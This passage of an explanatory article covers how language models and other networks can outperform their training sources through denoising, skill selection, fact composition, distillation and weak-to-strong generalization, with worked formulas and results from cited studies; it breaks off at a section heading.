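Here rₐ(x) is expert a's expected score on question x, g(a|x) is the share of the text about x that a wrote, and E is the average over the test. The product is positive on any question where the expert with the higher expected score also wrote more. So, on the whole, experts have to write more about the questions they know better than the other expert does.

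The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If a scored 90 on both subjects and wrote 80% of the text on each, while b scored 30 on both, the inequality would hold, but the imitator would score 78, below a's 90.

Abreu and colleagues tested both effects on a language model, using a large set of linked facts about invented people and places so that the model could not already know the answers. To test denoising, they simulated experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero, but close to 20% at temperature 1, as the theory predicts.

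To test selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert different strengths. They also varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew. At one extreme, an expert who was right about an area 30% of the time mentioned a fact from it 30% of the time. At the other, experts mentioned everything, whether or not they knew it. With enough experts who kept mostly to their strengths, the model came close to a perfect score, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Its accuracy dropped as the experts strayed further from what they knew.

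On some subjects, the people who write the most know the least. Cunningham points out that a model that answers questions about insects like an entomologist will, for the same reason, answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. He expects imitation to do badly on conspiracy theories and partisan politics too. His mathematical model shows that imitation can also do badly when real experts write about everything. If two people each write down their best guess on every question, a model trained on their answers learns a blend of their views and does worse than either person on the questions that person had looked into.

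### Combining facts that nobody held together

Both effects so far reproduce answers that someone in the training data already had. Combining facts from different people can produce new answers. Cunningham illustrates this with equations, but it also works with parcels on a scale. Alice and Bob both know that three parcels weigh 17 kg together. Alice also knows that they weigh 13 kg without the second, and Bob knows that they weigh 14 kg without the third. Alice can work out that the second parcel weighs 4 kg, and Bob can work out that the third weighs 3 kg, but neither can tell what the first weighs. A model that learned from both could add 4 and 3, subtract the sum from 17, and get 10 kg for the first parcel.

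He gives a real example from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. It answered questions in Catalan fairly well, although Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text. Much of what it could say in Catalan must therefore have come from facts it had learned in other languages.

Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalization" and tested it with two-step questions. If one expert knows that Ana works for Tom, and another knows that Tom was born in Lima, neither can say where Ana's boss was born. The researchers trained a model with a billion weights on single facts from many experts, along with 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert knew both facts. They then asked it two-step questions whose facts came from different experts, and it had to answer straight away.

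The model had learned nearly all the single facts, but it answered only 34% of these questions correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20%. Rephrasing the single facts in several ways raised the score to 37%, while rephrasing the two-step examples made no difference. Letting the model write down the linking fact first (Tom, in the example) raised it to over 60%. Once that fact is written down, each remaining step is a question that some expert could answer, so the task becomes skill selection.

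Small models can do very badly without that help. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models could recall 97% of the single facts, but they were right only about 1% of the time when asked for the birthday of someone's friend. Larger models did no better.

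The researchers then added training text that combined facts about some of the people. The best mixture raised accuracy to 76% on two-step questions about those people, including questions the model had not practised on. Text that left out the friend's name, as the test questions did, worked well, but text that included the name had almost no effect on its own. None of the nine kinds of text they tried helped with people who had appeared only in plain biographies. The models had apparently learned to combine facts about particular people without learning to do so in general.

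The cause may be the order in which a model does its work. Language models pass their input through a stack of layers. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the layers of a small model and found that the lower ones worked out the link correctly. The upper layers then had to look up the second fact, but they had rarely needed to do so in training, because when a question required only one fact, the lower layers found the answer and the upper ones just passed it on. The model could therefore use a fact in the second step only if it had practised using that fact there. Most of the problem went away when the researchers ran the input through the same layers twice, which let the layers that had found the first fact also look up the second.

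That remedy may not work for ordinary language models, which learn to predict every token and not just the answer. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested several designs on questions whose link had not appeared in any two-step example. A standard model and one that reused its layers both answered almost none of them. They then built a new design that feeds the link into the second pass in the same form as an ordinary input token. Two of its three versions were almost perfect when trained only on answers. When the model had to predict every token, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

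Larger models are better at this, at least with familiar facts. The 2024 study *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* found that models such as GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts they had just learned, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one from pretraining. By late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could answer some questions that chain four or five real facts without writing anything down first. Real facts turn up in many contexts, so a large model has probably had practice combining them, which the invented biographies did not provide.

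Most current models also write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question, so the near-zero scores overstate the practical problem. Written reasoning doesn't remove the problem entirely, though, because not every task specifies which facts to combine, as a question about the birthplace of Ana's boss does. A researcher who wants to connect two distant fields has to suspect that a connection exists before looking for it.

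### Better assumptions and unspoken knowledge

The three effects correspond to the first three of Cunningham's five mechanisms, which he calls noise, specialization and interpolation. The remaining two are superior priors and tacit knowledge.

A prior is an assumption that a learner brings to the data. Learners with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same observations, so a model might find a pattern that the people who recorded the observations missed, as in the example of Brahe's journal. Cunningham adds that the wording of the prompt would then matter. If the model were asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it would imitate an astronomer's answer and repeat the errors of the astronomer's theory. If it were given the start of a logbook entry for 16 June, it would predict the observation itself, and might be right where the astronomer is wrong.

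Older evidence suggests that machines can have better priors than people. Cunningham cites research going back to the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas made better clinical judgements than experts when both worked from a few measurements. In 2023, he knew of no clear example from a language model.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot state. For example, someone may be able to pick the better of two sonnets without being able to say why. A model that has learned to predict such judgements contains the same knowledge in a form that a computer can use to search for the text people would rate highest. Cunningham's main example is a model that learned to summarise text from people's ratings of summaries. Readers preferred its summaries to human ones 70% of the time. However, he notes that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted, which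 would make the comparison unfair.

### Misconceptions that everyone shares

The distinction between random and systematic error also has a simple formula. Suppose each person's answer is the truth, plus an error b that everyone shares, plus a random error of their own with an average of zero and a variance of σ². If the random errors are independent, the average of n answers has an expected squared error of

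b² + σ²/n

Adding more people shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. For example, if a jar holds 1,000 beans, people's guesses might average 200 too low, with a standard deviation of 300. One person's guess would then typically be off by about 360 beans, the average of 100 guesses by about 202, and the average of a million by 200.

Voting can be less accurate than averaging. If most people believe something false, and each voter has a 40% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly, a majority of eleven is right 25% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. Low temperature can amplify a common error in a language model in the same way. If 60% of the relevant text repeats a myth and 40% corrects it, a model will repeat the myth 60% of the time at temperature 1 and almost every time near temperature zero. The low temperature that let the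 chess networks outperform their trainers would make this model less accurate than the text it learned from.

Skill selection can help if the people who know better also write more about the subject. Abreu and colleagues present it as the answer to this problem because they think people outside a field often share the same mistaken ideas about it. It fails when the experts hold those mistaken ideas too.

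A model trained on European astronomy from before 1500 would have learned from writers who nearly all placed the Earth at the centre of the universe, including those who knew most and wrote most. A majority vote among them would have confirmed the error, and so would deferring to the specialists. Records of the planets' observed positions were a better source, because those positions did not depend on what astronomers believed.

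## Students that outperform the model they copy

Researchers have trained many students that beat the single model they learned from. A vote among many trainers can remove a mistake that only some of them make, but a student with one teacher can't rely on a vote, and a perfect copy would repeat every mistake and earn the same score. Some of the students that beat their teacher had another source of information, such as the correct answers. Others copied imperfectly, in a way that left out some of the teacher's mistakes.

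### How distillation works

A teacher model's output contains more than its top answer. Given an image of a handwritten 3, it might assign a probability of 90% to 3, 9% to 8 and 1% to 5. An ordinary label records only that the digit is a 3, while these probabilities also show that this 3 looks a little like an 8. Distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

The smaller probabilities have little influence on training, so developers usually flatten the set first by raising the temperature. The low temperature that helped the chess networks does the opposite. At a temperature of 2, the three probabilities become about 70%, 22% and 7%. Developers flatten the student's probabilities in the same way, and training brings the two sets closer together.

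If correct labels are available, the student can learn from them too. The usual loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, combines both sources:

L = (1 − α) × log(1/p(y)) + α × T² × KL(q_T ‖ p_T)

Here p(y) is the probability the student gives to the correct label y, so the first term is large when the student is confidently wrong. In the second term, q_T and p_T are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q × log(q/p) over all possible answers, which is zero only when q and p match. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal that flattened probabilities produce.

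The number α sets how much the student learns from the teacher rather than from the correct labels. At α = 1 it learns only from the teacher, so the best possible student is an exact copy. At lower values, it also learns from the labels, which can correct the teacher's mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) used α = 0.7 and T = 2 to train small models for particle physics.

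### Students the same size as their teacher

Developers mostly use distillation to compress a large model into a smaller one, and expect to lose some quality. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues gave the student the same design and size as its teacher. They trained the teacher fully, then trained the student on the same data to predict the correct labels and match the teacher's probabilities, as described in *FS-BAN* (2022). The students clearly beat their teachers at image recognition and language modelling. Their error rates fell to 3.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and 15.5% on a version with a hundred categories.

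This was puzzling, because the students had seen no new data. One explanation is smoothing. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analysed a simpler kind of model, which fits a curve to data points, and proved that each round of distillation leaves the model fewer building blocks for its curve, so fine detail disappears first. Much of that detail is noise in the training data. Suppose, for illustration, that each round keeps 99% of the real pattern and 50% of the noise. After three rounds, 97% of the pattern remains but only about 13% of the noise. After a hundred rounds, almost no noise remains, but only about 37% of the pattern is left. The paper likewise found that a few rounds can help but further rounds make the model worse.

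The other explanation is that the student combines features that separate networks might learn. According to *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020), many objects can be recognised in several ways. One network might identify cats mainly by their ears, while another with a different random starting point relies on whiskers. An ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks, can use both. A student that learns to match the first network while also learning to recognise whiskers on its own gets some of the same benefit in a single network.

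A later test suggests the benefit is only partial. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) compared the averaged predictions of successive generations of students on CIFAR-10 with those of independently trained networks. The independent networks did better, as one would expect if each generation inherits some of the previous one's tendencies.

Under either explanation, the student gains no knowledge from outside the training data. The teacher had not made the best use of its examples. In *Knowledge Distillation* (2022), Kaplun, Malach and colleagues studied an extreme case, a teacher that reproduces the noise in its data. If people mislabel 20% of the cats in a training set as dogs, a large network may memorise the labels and then call up to 20% of new cats dogs. They call such a network a sampler because its answers resemble random draws from the noisy labels.

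A sampler can be a good teacher even though it is a poor classifier. The team's teachers, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, got 81.3% of test images right on average. The researchers then had one teacher label about five million similar photographs, and a student trained on those labels got 86.8% right. The student had far too many examples to memorise, so it learned which label was most common for each kind of image, much as the digit network did with random wrong labels. When one of ten teachers, chosen at random, labelled each photograph, the student got 90.0% right. The proof that this works relies on having several teachers, since one network may make the same mistake on many similar images.

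### When the student writes and the teacher scores

Language models pose a further difficulty. A student trained on its teacher's text practises continuing that text, but in use it has to continue its own. After one clumsy step, it may be in a situation that never came up in the teacher's examples. On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student do the writing:

1. The student answers a question or attempts a task.
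2. The teacher reads the attempt and, at each token, computes its own probabilities for what should come next.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The improved student makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

This gives much more detailed feedback than a single reward at the end. The version that compares probabilities for every possible token can also strengthen a choice the student has never made, which ordinary reinforcement learning can't do.

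If the student gives a token probability p and the teacher gives it q, the basic version of the method changes the token's score in proportion to q − p. So if the student chooses a step 80% of the time and the teacher would choose it 30% of the time, training makes the step less likely, even if it led to the right answer. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) points out this problem and proposes giving more weight to the teacher's choices that would improve the student's final result.

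### Overshooting the teacher

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Teacher* that small students often pass the teacher partway through training and then fall back, although a student under this kind of pressure should approach its teacher's level and stop there. Their main test was ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it on a side table. They trained a Qwen model with 2 billion weights on feedback from one with 27 billion, and a small Gemma model on feedback from one with 31 billion.

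| Tasks completed in ALFWorld (%) | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 80.0 | 68.9 |
| Student before training | 11.6 | 16.5 |
| Student at its peak | 86.1 | 82.8 |
| Student at the end of training | 80.7 | 73.7 |

At its peak, each student completed 57.4% of the tasks its teacher usually failed, and still completed over 93% of the tasks its teacher usually completed. The teachers' success rates on the tasks they usually failed were 16.0% and 4.7%.

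Zhong and colleagues explain this as a race between repairing the student's weak moves and eroding its good ones. In the apple task, the Qwen student at first almost never went to the microwave, but by the fifteenth update it did so 87% of the time. Meanwhile, its probability of making the correct next move, heating the apple, fell from 82% to 58%, because the teacher gave that move a probability of only 8%. The student now completed the task because it usually went to the microwave and, once there, still heated the apple more often than not.

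A task that requires two correct decisions shows how a student can briefly outperform its teacher. The teacher gets each decision right 83% of the time, so it succeeds 0.83 × 0.83 = 69% of the time. The student gets the first right 99% of the time but the second only 10%, so it succeeds about 10% of the time. If training improves the second decision quickly and worsens the first slowly, the student briefly gets the first right nearly 99% of the time and the second 83%, so it succeeds 82% of the time. With more training, both probabilities settle at 83%, and the advantage disappears. In this model, a student that starts out no better than the teacher at either decision can never outperform it.

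The real overshoot was also short-lived. Nine of eleven training runs, using several versions of on-policy distillation, rose above the teacher or an earlier peak and then declined. Stopping early only partly helps, because performance peaks at different times on different tasks. The Gemma student's success rate on one type of task fell from 74% to 28% while the student was still improving on others.

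The gains lasted when the team gave the training procedure a signal showing which attempts had succeeded. If a successful attempt included a step that the student rated as more likely than the teacher did, the procedure ignored the teacher's correction. It also kept the step's probability from drifting far below 50%. The students then finished at 91.0% and 88.9%, above their earlier peaks. However, the teacher no longer provided all the supervision, because the success signal came from the game. The teacher's feedback still helped, since ordinary reinforcement learning with the same success signal did 5.5 points worse on average across three tests with the Qwen student.

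Students don't always outperform their teachers. On a set of simulated science experiments, the Gemma student peaked at 53.9% under ordinary distillation, below its teacher's 61.1%. The teachers were also general-purpose models that had not practised these games, while the students made thousands of attempts, so a teacher with similar practice might have been harder to beat.

### Where the surplus comes from

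The particle physics study shows how correct labels can help a student outperform its teacher. Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. The models have to pick out the jets that came from top quarks among the much more common background jets. One measure of error is how often a model scores a background jet above a top-quark jet. A teacher called ParT made this mistake 1.43% of the time. A student with less than a tenth as many weights made it 1.49% of the time after training on labels alone, and 1.38% after training on both the labels and ParT's probabilities. The differences are small but several times larger than the variation between runs.

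The student outperformed ParT when trained on both the labels and ParT's probabilities, but not when trained on the labels alone. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the labels correct some of the teacher's mistakes, while the teacher's softer probabilities discourage overconfidence. They kept α at 0.7 throughout, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Beating the teacher also depended on the teacher being weak. All five students of about this size beat ParT, two of them even before distillation, but none caught up with the strongest teacher.

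In the household game, part of the surplus came from the student's own choices. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition that a student outperforms its teacher if its advantage on the inputs it handles better outweighs its deficit on the rest. In the Gemma experiment, most of the student's useful differences from its teacher developed during distillation. The steps that Zhong's team protected had a median probability of only 0.2% before training.

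A student's earlier training can help in mathematics as well. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary on-policy distillation devotes much of its training to style. The gap between teacher and student was 3.5 times larger on tokens for wording and layout than on tokens with mathematical content. Their method instead compares the student with its own base model to find which tokens later training made more or less likely. It pushes a token's probability further in the same direction only if the teacher's probabilities also favor that direction, and the size of the push depends on how far the student's probability had already moved.

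An 8-billion-weight student raised its average on six mathematics tests from 37.03% to 76.11%, passing its 30-billion-weight teacher, which averaged 73.82%. The training used no correct answers or rewards. Ordinary on-policy distillation took the same student to 65.74%. The lead over the teacher is modest, and four of the six tests have only 30 problems each. In the other four pairings of teacher and student, the student's average stayed below the teacher's. The teacher was also needed, because a smaller student that reinforced its own habits without the teacher's agreement ended up writing answers of about six tokens and got every problem wrong.

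Early in training, this method also made a small student about half as uncertain about its next token as ordinary distillation did. Lower uncertainty can raise a score without adding knowledge, as low-temperature sampling does, but the small student still finished well below its teacher. So lower uncertainty alone doesn't explain the 8-billion-weight student's lead.

The effect is clearer in text diffusion models, which fill in many missing tokens at once. Because these models pick each token separately, they may complete the name of a city as "Los York", even though they have learned both "Los Angeles" and "New York". Hoogeboom, Ruhe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Tokens*, trained students to generate text in fewer steps than their teachers. The students had to select one combination before picking the tokens, and their text was as good as the teachers' or better. This fixed a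 weakness in how the teachers generated text, without requiring the students to have learned more than the teachers.

Some methods aim past the teacher on purpose. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A Stronger Teacher Within*, worked with models that use only a few of their many internal components, called experts, for each token. They made a teacher from a copy of the model that used more experts, improved it through reinforcement learning, and distilled the result back into the original. In the last step they exaggerated the difference between the teacher and the starting student. The target probability of each response is proportional to

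π₀ × (π_T / π₀)^λ

where π₀ is its probability under the starting student, π_T is its probability under the teacher, and λ is greater than 1. Suppose the starting student chooses the better of two answers 40% of the time and the teacher 60%. With λ = 1.5, the target is about 69%. The final models often beat the teachers that used more experts. But the formula exaggerates every change, so if the teacher had learned to prefer the worse answer, the student would prefer it even more strongly.

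### What a single teacher can pass on

On-policy distillation passes on skills much better than it passes on facts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested the two separately on made-up problems. When the teacher had a skill that the student lacked, the student's accuracy rose from almost nothing to over 95% in all four models. When the teacher had extra facts, the student's accuracy never got much above 30%. The student kept spreading its probability over several possible answers where the teacher concentrated it on one.

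Even with skills, much of the gain may come from making the student more reliable. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured how often small students solved mathematics problems in one attempt and in many. It reports that distillation improved the one-attempt rate but never raised it to the level that the same student had reached with many attempts before distillation. The gains came from problems that the student could already solve some of the time. The students also stayed below their teachers, with the largest gaps for the smallest students.

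A stronger teacher can even make the student worse. Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, trained the same student with different teachers on competitive programming. The student's score rose from 7.10 to 13.55 out of 100 when the teacher was a copy of the student already improved by reinforcement learning, but fell below 4 with either of two stronger models. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise found that the strongest of its four teachers was the least effective, and argues that a teacher's probabilities have to distinguish the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. In particle physics, by contrast, stronger teachers almost always produced better students. The student there had to match only one probability per jet, which is probably easier than following an unfamiliar way of reasoning over thousands of tokens.

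*HuluOPD* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that students inherit a teacher's limits. It distilled five specialist models, each for a different kind of medical image, into one small student without using any correct answers. It did this for two students, with 4 billion and 0.8 billion weights. Across 87 datasets, the larger student gained about 0.7 points for every point of the teacher's initial lead, and the smaller gained about 0.6. Where the teacher had no lead, they gained nothing. Neither student beat its teachers on any of the tests, although these scores are for the finished models and would not show whether a student briefly did so during training.

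The students also became less accurate on questions that their teachers got wrong. When teacher and student were both wrong, the larger student chose the teacher's wrong answer 72% of the time, up from 55% before distillation. For the smaller student, the figure rose from 44% to 65%. Overall, the students still gained about ten times as much as they lost. Agarwal's team found the same pattern in jets. After distillation, every student repeated more of its own teacher's mistakes but corrected many more mistakes than it added.

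Students copy such mistakes because the mistakes often follow a pattern. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network until it got 63.1% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs right, then had it label the 50,000 training photographs. He kept only the 18,768 it had labelled wrongly and trained a new network on them. The new network never saw a correct label, yet it got 49.7% of the test photographs right, compared with 10% for random guessing.

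In a reply to Wallace, the researchers whose work he discussed suggested how this might happen. The first network may have linked green backgrounds with frogs, and so mislabelled a horse in a field as a frog. A network that learns from this label learns the same link, which helps it recognize many real frogs. More distillation from the same teacher would only strengthen the link. To unlearn it, the student needs information from another source, such as a correct label or the result of trying the task.

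## Strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

Pretraining can be one of those other sources. A large language model learns a great deal before fine-tuning, so a supervisor's wrong label may conflict with something the model has already learned. Researchers use the term weak-to-strong generalization for cases where a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. They study it mainly because people may have to supervise models that are better than them at a task.

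### The OpenAI experiment

In 2023 a team at OpenAI tested the idea with small models in place of people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. For each task, they followed the same steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels. This was the weak supervisor.
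2. The supervisor labelled a fresh set of examples, making mistakes along the way.
3. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score was the ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Because the PGR is a ratio, it can make a small gain look large. With a supervisor at 88 and a ceiling of 90, a student that scores 89 also has a PGR of 0.5.

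The team used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 standard language tests, which they turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. The second was to find the best first move in chess puzzles. The third was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, as a reward model does.

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but by very different amounts. On the language tests, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, they recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors, but could recover over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When predicting human preferences, they usually recovered about 10%. This last result is the most worrying for developers because they rely on reward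 models to train chatbots.

A different method helped on each task. In chess, it helped to use models of intermediate size, each labelling puzzles for the next. On the preference task, the students recovered another 10 to 20 percentage points if they first learned to predict the text of the conversations, without seeing any ratings.

The biggest improvement came on the language tests, from an extra term in the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. It changes the target that the student learns to match on each question to

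(1 − α) × w + α × s

where w is the supervisor's probability for "yes" and s is the student's own current answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70%, but the student leans towards "no". With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or about 18%, so training pushes the student further towards "no", against the label. The team raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, which gave the student some time to learn from the supervisor what the task was.

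With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary of the work, reports that GPT-4 trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The method slightly hurt the performance of smaller students. It could also hurt performance on tests where larger models do worse than smaller ones, presumably because it reinforces a student's confident mistakes. The method relied on the team knowing that half the correct answers were "yes", and balancing answers this way is practical only when there are few possible answers.

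### Why the student does not copy every mistake

Students trained on a supervisor's labels do tend to learn some of the supervisor's mistakes, and a perfect copy of the supervisor would have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw this in their experiments. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once. On the language tests, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, even though they have more capacity to copy.

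The errors a student copies depend on which errors it can represent. Suppose a student can only fit straight lines and has to learn four values from a supervisor's labels. The table shows two supervisors and the line that best fits each one's labels.

| | Values | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0 |
| Supervisor A | 13, 19, 29, 43 | 5 |
| Student of A | 11, 21, 31, 41 | 1 |
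| Supervisor B | 7, 19, 31, 43 | 5 |
| Student of B | 7, 19, 31, 43 | 5 |

The student can only fit a straight line. It drops most of supervisor A's error because A's labels follow a curve, but it copies supervisor B's error exactly because B's labels lie on a straight line with the wrong slope.

The student of A differs from its supervisor by 2 on every value, so their average squared disagreement is 4. This is also how much the student's error improved, from 5 to 1. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, credit the general rule to Charikar and colleagues:

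supervisor's error − student's error = average squared disagreement between them

The rule holds when the student finds the closest fit it can represent and can also represent the truth. A student that can't represent the truth adds an error of its own and may end up worse than its supervisor.

Disagreement measures the gain only when the student was trained to fit the labels but could not reproduce their errors. A student that ignored its labels would also disagree with them a great deal, but it would learn nothing.

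Burns and colleagues found the same pattern when they created sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of error. When the errors were random, the student could not predict them and became far more accurate than its labels, as the digit network did. When they built the supervisor so that the student could reproduce its errors perfectly, the student barely improved on it.

The two supervisors in the table also illustrate the main finding of Li and Cai. A and B are equally accurate, and their individual errors have the same sizes (3, 1, 1 and 3), but A is a much better supervisor for this student. Choosing supervisors by accuracy, or giving more weight to the most accurate ones, can therefore be a mistake.

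Unlabelled data is not always enough to tell which supervisor is better. Without the correct answers in the table, it would be impossible to tell from the labels which student's line was closer to the truth. A few correct labels can help. For example, if the first value were known to be 10, the student of A, which has 11, would look better than the student of B, which has 7. Li and Cai prove that the number of correct labels needed to choose between supervisors depends partly on the number of supervisors, but not on the size of the student's representation. Their proofs cover only students whose output is a linear function of their training labels, which excludes a fully fine-tuned language model.

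### Learning the pattern before the noise

A large neural network can fit patterns far more complex than a straight line, including many of its supervisor's errors. It may still avoid copying those errors if it learns the true pattern faster and training stops before it fits them.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case simple enough for exact mathematics. A random feature network has two layers, and training adjusts only the second, because the first is random and stays fixed. The teacher has fewer neurons than the student and learns from correct answers as well as its size allows. The student starts from zero and learns only from the teacher's output.

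The teacher's output is a sum of many patterns, and the student learns some much faster than others. After training for a time t, it has learned a share

1 − e^(−ψt)

of each pattern, where ψ is the speed at which it learns that pattern. Suppose the true pattern has a speed of 1, and the teacher's errors are spread over patterns with a speed of 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99.3% of the true pattern and only 4.9% of the errors. At t = 500, it has learned 99.3% of the errors too.

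If the student's training stops at the right time, its error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of around 0.01, and a teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce one with around 0.0001, though the exact figures also depend on a constant factor. Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error can't fall below three quarters of the square of the teacher's error.

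In October 2026, Oliveira and Paquette showed in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that networks with ReLU neurons, a standard type, can achieve this squared improvement. Their result depends on a simplifying assumption about the random features, which their simulations support. They also worked out when the gain shrinks or disappears.

Without early stopping, the student reproduces the teacher. A teacher too small to have learned the pattern also helps little, because squaring an error close to 1 barely reduces it. If the teacher's error is 0.95, the student's is at least 0.90 by the paper's calculation. The gain can also shrink when the truth combines patterns the student learns quickly with ones it learns slowly, because it may have to train so long for the slow ones that it picks up more of the teacher's errors.

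The gain also depends on how well the teacher was trained. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how fast error falls as the amount of data grows. The student's error cannot fall faster than the teacher's if the teacher's settings are already optimal, but if those settings are poor, the student's error may fall at the best possible rate, even where the teacher's error has stopped falling.

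Results like these apply to particular kinds of model. The limit found by Medvedev's team, for example, does not apply to a student that starts from a pretrained solution. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, proved that under some conditions a strong student learns to classify correctly from labels that are close to random guesses.

A student can outperform its teacher without being a stronger model. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave teacher and student the same capacity and training rule, and trained both to the end. The teacher learned from noisy data, and the student learned from the teacher's predictions on new inputs. The student outperformed the teacher if it saw the right number of examples.

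When there are fewer examples than adjustable weights, many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest weights. As a result, the student can't copy the teacher exactly. It misses too much of the true pattern if it has too few examples, and can learn the teacher's noise along with the pattern if it has too many. Between those extremes, it can lose more noise than pattern. For some kinds of data, the range where the student can do better than the teacher splits into two, and between them the student does worse.

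This finding comes from linear models, but Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a large 2025 study of distillation in language models that found something similar. Beyond a certain point, adding examples labelled by the same weaker teacher reduced the student's advantage towards zero, even when the student was much more capable.

### Choosing which labels to trust

Developers can also remove errors before the student trains on them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a weak teacher's answer is right. The network's input is the teacher's internal activations as it finishes its answer, which can contain signs of a mistake that are missing from the answer. The student then trains only on the answers with the highest predicted reliability.

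The team trained this filter on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, then used it on five other sets. The table shows the average percentage of test questions that each of three students answered correctly. OLMo and Qwen are families of open models, and the numbers after their names are their sizes in billions of weights. Each student's teacher was the smallest model the team used from the same family.

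| | OLMo 7B | OLMo 13B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 43.1 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Student before training | 65.1 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Trained on randomly chosen teacher labels | 69.3 | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Trained on labels chosen by the filter | 73.7 | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Trained on correct labels | 73.8 | 81.2 | 87.0 |

The filtered labels were statistically as good as correct ones for five of the eight students and better for one. Choosing the labels the teacher was most confident about worked less well, and took the larger OLMo student only to 75.1%.

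These students were trained on few wrong labels. The Qwen teacher got only about half of the test questions right, but 98% of its labels that passed the filter were correct. So the experiment mainly shows that a weak teacher's activations can be used to identify which of its answers are right, and that those answers are enough to train a much stronger student.

The method also worked in mathematics, where fewer of the selected labels were correct. A teacher that scored 4.3% helped raise a student with 4 billion weights from 10.9% to 22.0%. Training on correct answers raised the student to 22.9%, and even training on randomly chosen labels raised it to 19.6%.

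The filter must learn from questions with known answers, and it became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. For a task that nobody can do, developers would have to train it on easier questions of the same kind and hope it still worked on the hard ones. The mathematics experiment was a modest test of this, since the filter learned from easier problems than those it later judged.

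### What the student already knew

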